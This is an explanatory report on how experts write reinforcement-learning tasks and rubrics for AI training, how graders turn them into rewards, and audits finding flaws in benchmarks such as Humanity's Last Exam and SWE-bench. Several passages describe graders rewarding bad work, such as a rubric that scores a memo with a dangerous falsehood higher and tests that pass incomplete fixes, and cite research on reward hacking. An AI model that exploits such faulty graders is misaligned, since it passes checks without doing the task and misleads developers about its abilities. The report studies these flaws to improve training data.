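# Quality control over the experts who write AI training tasks and rubrics

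## What do experts write for AI training, and how does it become a reward?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of human writing. Much of its later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. This requires a steady supply of problems and a way to score the answers. Developers started with mathematics and programming because a computer can check the results. For law, medicine, finance and much of science, they pay specialists to write the problems and describe what a good answer looks like.

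The unit of sale is the task, which consists of a prompt that sets a goal and a grader that scores the model's attempt. The grader can be a program, a test or a judging model. The environment is whatever the model works in during the attempt, such as a folder of files or a copy of some office software. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a January 2026 piece by the research group Epoch AI, note that the trade uses "task" and "environment" loosely because companies often build and sell the two together. The specialist who writes a task is its author, and anyone else who checks it before acceptance is a reviewer.

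### A physics question and a contract

Suppose a physicist writes this prompt: "A solid ball starts from rest and rolls without slipping down a ramp 0.70 meters high. How fast is it moving at the bottom?" Some of the energy goes into spinning the ball, so the speed is √(10gh/7), or 3.1 meters per second, which the physicist records as the answer key. The environment is minimal, perhaps just a calculator. The grader is a few lines of code that extract the final number from the model's answer and compare it with the key. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model on mathematics this way. The model gave its final answer in a fixed format, a rule checked it against the key, and the reward did not depend on whether the model's reasoning was sound.

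A contract review can't be graded by matching a single number. Suppose a lawyer writes this task: "Our client is about to sign the attached software license. Which terms should it renegotiate, and why?" The environment holds the license, an email thread and the client's purchasing policy. Instead of an answer key, the lawyer writes a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and a judging model marks each criterion as met or not met. Here is a five-line rubric, with the marks for two memos a model might produce.

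| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the license caps the supplier's liability at three months' fees | +10 | met | met |
| States that the license renews for two years unless the client gives 90 days' notice | +8 | met | met |
| Recommends taking data breaches out of the liability cap | +7 | not met | met |
| Points out that the client's policy rules out foreign governing law | +5 | not met | met |
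| Tells the client that it can terminate at any time (it cannot) | −10 | not met | met |

The weights follow the scheme in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions from the data company Scale AI. Experts gave each criterion a whole-number weight from −10 to +10. Each criterion also had to test one thing, contain everything needed to judge it, and be plain enough that most readers would agree on the verdict. PRBench rubrics have 10 to 30 criteria. Five is closer to the average of 4.57 for the law tasks in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Mercor.

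*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts marks into a reward by adding the weights of the good criteria that the response meets to the absolute weights of the bad ones that it avoids, then dividing by the sum of all absolute weights. Memo A scores (10 + 8 + 10) / 40 = 0.70. Memo B, which contains a dangerous falsehood, scores higher, at 30 / 40 = 0.75. A blank page scores 0.25 because it avoids the falsehood. If the lawyer halves the four positive weights, A scores higher, with 0.76 to B's 0.60. All five criteria are accurate in both versions and the judging model made no mistakes, so a more accurate judge would not help. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach the same view of badly specified rubrics in general in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders.

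Developers have tried using language models instead of experts to write rubrics. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models wrote rubrics of 7 to 20 items from reference answers, because human-written rubrics were scarce in medicine and science. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, argues in Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that a model cannot reliably write criteria for its own mistakes and might get half of them wrong. Foody has a commercial interest in this claim, because Mercor sells access to human experts.

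### How the score changes the model

In the method that DeepSeek used, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, 16 in DeepSeek's case. The grader gives each attempt *i* a reward *r*, and the training software compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result is the attempt's advantage. If it is positive, the software adjusts the model to make that attempt more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The advantage compares an attempt only with other attempts at the same task.

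Suppose the physicist forgets the spin, treats the ball as a block sliding without friction, and records 3.7 meters per second as the key. Of the model's eight attempts, seven account for the spin and answer 3.1, and one makes the physicist's mistake and answers 3.7. The grader gives that one a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The wrong attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven right ones gets −0.38, so training reinforces only the wrong attempt. With the correct key, the same eight attempts would have received the same advantages with opposite signs.

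The pass rate, the share of attempts that the grader marks as successful, is 12.5% here. Anyone who looks only at that figure would conclude that this physics problem is hard but solvable.

If all eight attempts answer 3.1, none matches the key. Every reward is 0, every attempt equals the average, and every advantage is 0. The model learns nothing from the task and the developer has wasted the computing time. (The same happens when every attempt succeeds, which is why a task that has become too easy is also useless.)

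How much damage wrong rewards do in a whole training run is a matter of dispute, and the experiments use small open models and public data, not the private sets that developers buy. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on 374 short programming problems and inverted all the scores in a group at random. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average result stayed within one percentage point of clean training, although the error bars allow for a larger loss. The arithmetic explains why. If a group flips with probability *p*, its expected advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times the true one, which points the right way as long as *p* is below one half. But they drew the errors afresh each time a problem came up. A wrong answer key is wrong every time, and they say that their controlled tests do not cover errors of that kind. (Two of them list only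 Handshake AI, a seller of training data, as their employer. The third also works at ETH Zurich.)

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the rolling ball. Zhu and Kang took wrong answers that a model had given to mathematics problems and trained the same model with them as answer keys. When every key was wrong, accuracy was 8 to 10% lower than with clean training. When a tenth were wrong, it was about 1.5% lower. Using random numbers as keys did worse than either and left the model less accurate than before training, presumably because answers that occasionally match by chance still get reinforced. Zhu and Kang also checked 600 database-query tasks from BIRD, a public training set, by hand and corrected the 372 in which they found errors. Training on the uncorrected human-written versions lowered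 accuracy by 5 to 12% compared with the corrected ones.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Training seems to tolerate scattered errors, and even a modest share of consistently wrong answer keys lowers average test scores only slightly. But those averages are a poor guide to performance in the subject where the keys were wrong, which is where one would expect the harm.

### From developer to accepted task

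When an AI developer wants its model to improve at something, such as reviewing contracts, it can hire experts directly to write training tasks. OpenAI and xAI both have teams for this, but much of the work goes through vendors, companies that recruit experts and sell the tasks they write. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, name Mercor, Surge and Handshake among these vendors. Experts are typically hired for at least three months. Software engineers build the training environment, while the experts design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what earns a reward. Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, according to Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

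The experts who write the tasks see very little of this process. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), the Chinese version of a magazine feature, follows a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. They wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours and then went to reviewers. Managers called the buyer only "the client" and never explained the purpose of the work. The project stopped two days after Katya started.

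Little is known about what reviewers do in private projects, but the public benchmark PRBench shows what a vendor's process can look like. A second expert reviewed and edited each task and sent comments back to the author. Software then checked the criteria against the drafting rules, staff looked at a random sample, and finally an independent expert marked each criterion as valid or not. Training tasks need one more test because the model has to attempt them. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody describes running ten attempts by the model the customer wants to improve, scoring each with the rubric, and having people and software check whether the scores make sense.

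An environment can still turn out to be unusable after it has been accepted. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W, who worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes vendors' environments so broken that the model learned the wrong things, the training run was wasted, and the researchers threw out what they had bought.

### What a task costs

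Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. One founder had heard of $20,000 but called it rare. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Foody gives similar figures, with $2,000 as an example and a range of $50 to $10,000. The task author's time is a large part of the cost.

The developer then pays for the computing. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, 2025) projected that an attempt would soon use about 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts per task, the computing for one task would cost $480 in one training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. They concluded that developers should pay far more for each task, since a cheap one wastes expensive compute. They wrote this for their company, Mechanize, which sells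 such tasks.

The estimate is probably high. It attributes the 64 attempts to DeepSeek's run, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports 16, which would lower the figures to $120 and $600. It also values compute at the retail price of a top model. Foody mentions a run on 1,800 tasks that used about $500,000 of compute, or about $280 per task, although that run trained GLM 4.7, an open model rather than a frontier developer's flagship. Still, all these figures are of the same order of magnitude as the price of the task. A task with a wrong key, an unclear prompt or a rubric that rewards the wrong thing can therefore cost the developer about twice its price, before counting any harm to the model.

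The founders and researchers in the Epoch AI interviews mostly saw quality control, rather than a shortage of experts, as the main constraint. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck that people see" and said that finding experts was not that hard compared with managing them and checking their work. A researcher at a smaller AI developer worried about how to motivate contractors and how to tell whether they were secretly using language models to write the tasks. The sample is small, at eighteen mostly anonymous people, and some of them sell quality control. But buyers raised the problem as well as sellers, and one founder said it limited the company's own revenue, an admission unlikely to attract customers.

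### Why the evidence comes from benchmarks

Outsiders can almost never examine training tasks. Most environment vendors serve developers under exclusive contracts, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors work under hefty non-disclosure agreements. Benchmarks, the task sets researchers use to measure models, are often public, so anyone with the expertise can download one, redo the questions and count the errors. Most measured flaw rates come from such checks.

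Inferring how training tasks are written from published benchmarks is reasonable up to a point, because the writing is so similar. Vendors of training data also publish benchmarks, including Scale AI's PRBench and Mercor's APEX-Agents. In October 2026, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) added 50 tax environments with 1,789 files. Foody says prompts and graders can be used for either purpose, and the 1,800-task run trained an open model on tasks from the APEX-Agents dataset, which raised its score in corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%. The scoring can differ, however. Vidgen and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if it meets every criterion, but they note that the share of criteria met can be more informative for training because it rewards partial progress.

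Orders for training tasks can be much larger than published benchmarks. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks, and 256 experts worked on it. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one, and according to Foody, some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month. Probably not every task in an order that large gets as much attention as a vendor gives to the few hundred it publishes under its own name. Vendors pay for the benchmarks they release as research and advertising, and outsiders may find the mistakes. When a developer pays a vendor to deliver training tasks, only the developer's own staff are in a position to complain.

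However, the developer runs its model on every training task many times, so it may notice problems that a benchmark's makers might miss. A benchmark can usefully include tasks that no current model solves, since they leave room to measure progress. In training, a model learns nothing from such tasks, so buyers usually ask for at least an occasional success. The physicist's task, with its wrong answer key, would fail that requirement if no attempt matched the key, but would pass if one attempt in eight did.

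## How often are expert-written tasks wrong?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 questions that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote for Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Four groups have audited all or part of it and found flaw rates from 15% to 43%, though one possible reading of the largest audit gives 73%. Most of the spread comes from which questions the auditors examined and what they counted as a flaw. The other physics and coding audits below also cover benchmarks, except for the audit of BIRD, a training set that Zhu and Kang corrected by hand.

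HLE should have fewer errors than most question sets, and the outside auditors counted only those left after its creators had reviewed and corrected it. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe every question as having an unambiguous, easily verified answer. They accepted only questions that leading models failed, and reviewers with graduate degrees then examined those in two rounds. After the release, they invited the public to report errors. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, they removed every correctly flagged error before settling on the final 2,500 questions in April 2025.

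### Biology and chemistry

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific papers, reported that published research directly contradicted 29 ± 3.7% of the answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It checked all 321 of these questions with its own literature agent and some independent specialists (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). They found support for about half of the answers and classed around a fifth as "nuanced", meaning that the verdict depends on interpretation. Including these debatable answers would bring the 29% figure close to 50%.

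When published papers contradict an answer, that is good evidence, but not proof, that the answer is wrong. Papers can be wrong, and HLE's rules allowed question authors to draw on unpublished research, which the literature may not yet reflect. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* blurred this distinction by describing the answers as incorrect or misleading.

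The organizers' own figures are lower. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports two audit rounds of 200 questions each and an overall expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. (A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.) In biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, but it rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to mark a question as flawed. The paper notes that this rule is close to FutureHouse's setting. The counting rule alone could account for seven of the 11 percentage points between the two estimates.

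The rule matters this much because reviewers make mistakes in both directions. Suppose two reviewers work independently, each wrongly rejecting 5% of sound questions and catching 70% of flawed ones. If one objection is enough to flag a question, they flag 91% of the flawed questions and almost 10% of the sound ones. If both must object, they flag hardly any sound questions but only 49% of the flawed ones. Neither rule gives the true flaw rate, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

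### The whole exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They work at the Chinese company Alibaba, most of them outside its Qwen model team. Outside specialists separately judged each item's problem, answer and rationale (the author's worked solution). Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 items unchanged. For items that looked fixable, two expert teams independently proposed repairs and the in-house experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 repaired items. The other 689 remained unresolved.

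Only 27% of the items were sound as released. Counting all the others as flawed would give a flaw rate of 73%, which is too high for most purposes because an unresolved item isn't necessarily flawed. The repairs covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle an answer objectively, and items from vaguer fields were mostly left unresolved. Even in physics, the auditors could not decide on about two-thirds of the items they had not initially accepted, though a team with more physicists might have been able to.

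Many of the repairs also changed nothing but the rationale, which HLE's grader never reads. The test scores in *HLE-Verified* allow an estimate of how many. For seven models, Zhai and colleagues give the accuracy on text-only questions before and after the repairs, both for the full set and for the subset in which they had changed the problem or the answer. Scores outside that subset should stay roughly the same, so

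$$\text{share of questions changed} \approx \frac{\text{gain on the full set}}{\text{gain on the changed subset}}$$

GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full set and 38.04 on the changed subset. Dividing the first gain by the second implies that 26% of the questions were changed. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a repairable flaw in the problem or the answer. If the questions with images are similar, roughly two-fifths of the 1,143 repairs affected only the rationale. A quarter is probably the best single estimate for HLE as a whole, although some of the unresolved items must be flawed too.

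The auditors sorted the defects into 19 categories.

| Part of the item | Categories of defect |
|---|---|
| Problem (5) | Ambiguous or contradictory wording; false premise; missing information; conflict with accepted theory; notation that distorts the meaning |
| Rationale (10) | Redundant steps; circular reasoning; conflict with established facts; steps that contradict each other; a rule applied outside its scope; false content stated with confidence; a missing assumption; plausible reasoning with a subtle error; solution paths that disagree; notation errors |
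| Answer (4) | Incorrect; incomplete; too vague to verify; errors of notation or units |

This scheme counts both redundant steps in worked solutions and plainly wrong answers as defects. Plainly wrong answers make up most of the answer defects in every subject, from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. Defects in problem statements vary more by subject. Notation errors account for 95% of them in computer science, and ambiguous or contradictory wording accounts for 57% in physics. In biology and medicine, false premises are the most common kind, at 33%.

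A bad rationale does no harm in training if the grader only compares final answers. But if a language model writes the rubric from the reference answer, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, an error in the expert's reasoning can become a grading criterion.

### Physics

The highest error rate for HLE that doesn't count errors in rationales comes from physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a Yale-led project, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of HLE's 202 text-only physics questions. The model failed every attempt on 98 of them. Physicists then looked for the cause of each failure and found that 86 of the questions were flawed, the grader had rejected a correct answer in four cases, and the model was at fault in the other eight.

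One of the 86 concerns four stars and asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between a pair of stars. The answer key was −√2, which is impossible because a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The task's writer had derived the right expression but made a mistake in the final arithmetic. The correct value is 2 − √2, or about 0.59, which was the model's answer.

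The 86 flawed questions make up 43% of the 202. If the auditors are right about them, this is a minimum, because nobody examined the 104 questions that the model passed. If a share *f* of those are flawed as well, the flaw rate for the whole set is

$$\frac{86 + 104f}{202}$$

That comes to 48% if one in ten of the passed questions is flawed, and 53% if one in five is. A model can pass a flawed question by making the same mistake as its author, by guessing the intended meaning of an ambiguous prompt, or by having seen the answer in training.

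Models evidently often get credit for flawed questions. Ansari and colleagues also audited all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which specialists wrote on the theory of solids and liquids, and found flaws in 30. According to the original answer keys, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 36 of the 50 at least once in four attempts. That left 14 unsolved, so at least 16 of the 30 flawed questions were counted as solved. An audit of only the 14 unsolved questions would have missed them.

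CritPt is a set of 70 research-level physics challenges. Enough specialists were available to review 56 of them, and the review found flaws in 21. One challenge asked for the energy of a magnetic system to three decimal places without saying which of two common conventions to use for spin. The two answers differ by a factor of four. A physicist who always uses the same convention could easily read that prompt several times without noticing the omission. In a separate audit of CritPt, Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 problem statements.

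Scores rose sharply after the auditors corrected or removed the flawed questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's average went from 47% to 79% on HLE-Physics, from 61% to 87% on CMT-Benchmark and from 32% to 88% on CritPt. These gains differ a lot in how much evidence they give that the questions were flawed.

The auditors deleted 86 flawed questions from HLE-Physics, all of which the model had failed in the run used to select them. The model's original score of 47% corresponds to about 95 correct answers out of 202. The same 95 answers would be 82% of the remaining 116 questions, slightly more than the score the auditors measured. Deleting any 86 questions that the model could not solve would have raised the score by about as much, whether or not they were flawed.

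The rise on CMT-Benchmark is better evidence. The auditors repaired 29 questions and dropped one, so a higher score required answers that matched the corrected keys. Scores also rose for models from other companies, from 54% to 85% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and from 62% to 84% for Kimi K3, an open model.

CritPt is the hardest to interpret because its official answers are secret, so the auditors worked out their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the 56 challenges when graded against those answers, before any prompt was repaired. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from changing the answer key and grader. Ansari and colleagues suspect that the official grader rejects correct answers, which is plausible, but they can't check this for individual questions.

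### Coding tasks and a training set

Coding tasks need a different kind of audit because they are usually graded by hidden tests. In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a bug report from an open-source project and must write a fix that passes the hidden tests. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in 2024 after three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. These tasks are less comparable to commissioned work because the experts only selected them, while the bug reports and tests came from the projects' own histories.

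OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the tasks, which its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) to be flawed. In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that the prompt didn't mention. One task asked for a fix to pylint, a program that checks code, and the tests failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`. In another 26, the tests checked functionality that the prompt didn't ask for. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three.

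The 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, which is again a minimum. OpenAI also noticed that a later model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized information from the project's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the prompt left out.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and two groups reviewed those tasks separately. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, classified 200 as broken (27% of all public tasks). Human engineers, five to a task, classified 249 as broken (34%).

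Zhu and Kang's corrections to BIRD amount to a flaw rate of 62%. BIRD is a single dataset in a narrow field, so this rate is weak evidence of the quality of what a vendor delivers under contract. Still, it gives no reason to assume people take more care over training data than over benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues advise developers to expect errors in their training data, but they did not audit any.

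| Task set | Auditor | Examined | Counted as flawed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, chemistry and biology | FutureHouse, as reported by Ríos | 321 text-only questions | Answer contradicted by published research | 29% |
| HLE, all subjects | Phan and colleagues | Two samples of 200 | Expert disagreement | 15.4% |
| HLE, biology, chemistry and health | Phan and colleagues | A subset | Expert disagreement | 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
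| HLE, all subjects | Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Defect in problem, answer or rationale | 46% repaired, 28% unresolved |
| HLE, physics | Ansari and colleagues | The 98 of 202 that a model failed | Faulty prompt or key | 86, at least 43% of the set |
| CMT-Benchmark | Ansari and colleagues | All 50 | Faulty prompt or key | 30, or 60% |
| CritPt | Ansari and colleagues | 56 of 70 | Faulty prompt | 21, or 38% of those examined |
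| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | The 138 of 500 that a model often failed | Faulty prompt or tests | 82, at least 16% of the set |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | The 286 of 731 that a filter flagged | Faulty prompt or tests | 200 or 249, at least 27% or 34% of the set |
| BIRD (training set) | Zhu and Kang | 600 | Any error they corrected | 372, or 62% |

### How to read a flaw rate

Flaw rates are most misleading when they cover only tasks that a model failed. Ansari and colleagues found flaws in 88% of the HLE-Physics questions they examined, and OpenAI found them in 59% of its 138 coding tasks. These rates depend on the model as much as on the tasks. If, for example, 20% of the tasks in a set are flawed and any model passes 5% of the flawed ones, then 25% of the tasks failed by a weak model that solves 30% of the sound tasks will be flawed. For a strong model that solves 95% of the sound tasks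 in the same set, the figure will be 83%. Dividing the number of flawed tasks found by the size of the whole set removes this effect, but gives only a minimum flaw rate.

Looking at failures also reveals only the cases where a grader rejects good work. When a grader accepts bad work, the result counts as a success and nobody investigates it. In 9.4% of all SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the engineers chose as the main problem tests that let incomplete fixes through, about twice the share that the AI agents reported. Such tests inflate benchmark scores, and in training they reward the model for leaving the job unfinished.

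Ansari and colleagues count grader faults separately from flawed questions. This makes little difference for HLE-Physics, which had only four grader faults, but it matters more for the three benchmarks they sampled that are based on existing exercises and exams. Of 100 questions from PHYBench, 13 were flawed, and the grader had rejected a correct answer to 40 others. In one case the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. PRISM-Physics had 26 flawed questions and 48 grader faults in a sample of 100. Anyone training on these questions with their original graders would have to add the two numbers, since a correct answer gets no credit in either case.

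When only flawed questions are counted, the error rates are 13%, 18% and 26% for the three sets based on exercises and exams, well below the 38% to 60% for the sets that experts wrote from scratch. Years of use by students may have weeded out the worst problems. The comparison is rough because the auditors examined only failures in the exercise-based sets, but every question in CMT-Benchmark and most of those in CritPt.

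### What the auditors could have got wrong

Auditors are experts too, and they work on the same difficult questions as the authors. If they wrongly reject a share *a* of the sound tasks and miss a share *m* of the flawed ones, then a true flaw rate *f* produces an observed rate of

$$o = f(1 - m) + (1 - f)a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{o - a}{1 - m - a}$$

FutureHouse's 29% figure depends on how accurate its auditors were. If they rejected 15% of the sound answers and missed 10% of the wrong ones, the true share of wrong answers would be 19%, almost exactly what the organizers reported. If they rejected only 2% and missed 20%, it would be 35%. Both pairs of error rates are invented, but neither is absurd for questions this specialized. The stated margin of ±3.7 points doesn't account for auditors' mistakes.

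Disagreement among the auditors gives some idea of how large these errors could be. In the physics project, two PhD students independently reviewed 84 of the 98 failed HLE questions and disagreed about 24. In 13 cases, one reviewer blamed the question and the other blamed the model, and in the other 11 they disagreed about whether the question or the grader was at fault. A third reviewer settled each dispute. Excluding all the disputed questions still leaves at least 62 flawed ones, or 31% of the set, although some of these had only one reviewer. The 43% could therefore be somewhat too high, but the reviewers would have to be wrong about many undisputed questions to bring it down to the organizers' 15%.

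Agreement between these reviewers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review before giving their verdicts, which may have led them to the same conclusion. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, reviewers were told to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. This is a better safeguard, but each question had only one reviewer.

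Some corrections are debatable. One HLE question is about speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. Engineers sometimes test their setup by using the same model in both roles, and the question asked what acceptance rate to expect. The author's answer was slightly below 1, because the hardware rounds its calculations differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 1, arguing that the author had confused the theory with its implementation. But the question was about a practical check, and an engineer who has run it might well agree with the author.

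Most of the auditors also had some interest in the outcome. OpenAI and Alibaba develop models whose scores improve when questions turn out to be broken, FutureHouse was demonstrating its own literature agent, and the organizers of HLE were defending their benchmark. OpenAI's criticism of SWE-bench Verified is more credible than most in this respect, because OpenAI had built the set and publicly recommended it.

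## Does requiring that AI models fail a task select for wrong answer keys?

Yes, and the effect should get stronger as models improve. Buyers want tasks that current models can't yet do reliably, so many projects impose a model-failure requirement, accepting a draft only if models fail it wholly or mostly. A model can fail because the problem is hard or because it answered correctly and the author's key is wrong, and the grader records a zero in both cases. As models improve, a larger share of the tasks they fail are flawed, so a project that accepts only failed tasks ends up with that higher flaw rate.

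### The arithmetic

Let *e* be the share of drafts with a wrong key, *f* the chance that models fail a sound draft, and *g* the chance that they fail a wrongly keyed one. (*g* is slightly below 1 because a model occasionally makes the author's mistake.) A fraction *eg* of all drafts gets through with a wrong key and a fraction (1 − *e*)*f* gets through sound, so

$$\text{wrong share of accepted tasks} = \frac{eg}{eg + (1-e)f}$$

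Suppose authors write 1,000 drafts, 5% of them have a wrong key, and models fail 98% of those.

| Chance that models fail a sound draft (*f*) | Sound tasks accepted | Wrong keys accepted | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 49 | 9% |
| 10% | 95 | 49 | 34% |
| 2% | 19 | 49 | 72% |

The same 49 tasks with wrong keys are accepted each time, while the number of sound tasks accepted falls. To deliver 1,000 accepted tasks, a vendor would need about 1,900 drafts in the first case and 14,700 in the last.

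The denominator is the acceptance rate, which a vendor can get from its own records. If *e* and *g* hold steady, halving the acceptance rate doubles the share of accepted tasks with wrong answer keys. A vendor whose acceptance rate has fallen close to its authors' ordinary error rate is mostly accepting tasks with wrong keys.

The formula follows from arithmetic and holds for any pool of drafts. The prediction that things get worse over time requires further assumptions, mainly that *e* stays constant while *f* falls. But *e* could fall if authors check their keys against the better models, or rise because they have to write at the limit of their knowledge. The numbers also leave out any human review after the models have failed, and they cover only wrong keys. For an ambiguous prompt, *g* is lower because models often guess what the author meant.

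The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues gives an idea of how small *f* has become. After correcting three expert-written benchmarks, they gave several models four attempts at each question. The table shows how often three of the models failed all four attempts and, in brackets, the wrong share that failure rate would produce if *e* were 5% and *g* were 98%.

| Model | HLE-Physics (116 questions) | CMT-Benchmark (49) | CritPt (54) |
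|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model | 40% (12%) | 27% (16%) | 56% (8%) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, a fast open model | 22% (19%) | 22% (19%) | 37% (12%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9% (37%) | 2% (72%) | 6% (48%) |

The 2% is one question out of 49, and Qwen3.8-27B had no tools, while the other two did. On HLE-Physics, the auditors removed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, which inflates its score somewhat. Even so, the bottom row of the first table is plausible. These are hard questions written by specialists, yet requiring GPT-5.6 Sol to fail each one four times would reject at least nine in ten of the sound ones.

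### Building Humanity's Last Exam

HLE is the best-documented case of a model-failure requirement, although it is a benchmark and not a training set. Question writers tested each draft on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. All the models had to fail a short-answer question, but one could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. A first round of one to three reviews per question left 6,000 candidates. In the second round, organizers and reviewers they had trained picked the final set. They published 2,500 of those questions and kept others private.

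Contributors could earn rewards only for questions that the models had failed to answer correctly. The 50 best questions won $5,000 each, the next 500 won $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

If each of the 70,000 attempts had been a separate draft, the acceptance rate at the model stage would have been 19%. Assuming 5% of drafts had wrong answer keys, the formula gives a wrong share of 26% before human review. This matches, probably by luck, the quarter or so of HLE questions that later turned out to need a new problem statement or answer. The 5% is invented, and many of the attempts must have been second tries at the same question. If question writers tried each draft twice on average, the wrong share falls to 13%.

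Human review could have brought the share of wrong answers back down, but the organizers didn't design it for that. Under the first-round instructions, which Phan and colleagues reproduce, reviewers were to check whether the answer "makes sense as a possible response to the question". Skipping this check was "okay" if they lacked the background or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. The instructions put the average time for an entire review at three to five minutes. The version published in *Nature* leaves out the time limit and says only that reviewers "were not expected to verify the full accuracy" of the solutions. Few questions that require graduate training and that half a dozen models get wrong can take less than five minutes to solve, so the exemption probably covered most of the set.

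The scoring guides support the same conclusion. In the first round, a question earned 4 out of 5 if it required graduate-level knowledge or was difficult enough, and the only mention of a possibly wrong answer was under a separate "unsure" option. The second-round guide also graded mainly by difficulty and interest. Reviewers who score difficulty will reject sound and wrongly keyed questions at about the same rate, so the share of questions with wrong keys barely changes.

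Some of the instructions did help. Reviewers had to confirm that the models' answers were wrong, because the matching software sometimes rejected correct ones. The instructions also warned that models often got a question right once someone had fixed its mathematical formatting or replaced an image with text, which means the models had failed some drafts only because the drafts were hard to read.

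### Reworking a draft until the models fail

When models solve a draft question, its author can discard it or change it and try again. HLE's rules encouraged changes, such as adding answer choices, if a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. This is a sensible way to prevent lucky guesses, but repeated changes are a second way to introduce errors.

Suppose the models solve a sound draft, so the author adds a step, removes a hint or swaps a standard case for an exception. Each change has some chance *h* of breaking the task. The models almost always fail a broken version, so the author submits it. If they fail a sound version only, say, 10% of the time, the author usually has to change it again. The share of submitted versions that are broken is given by the earlier formula, with *h* in place of *e*.

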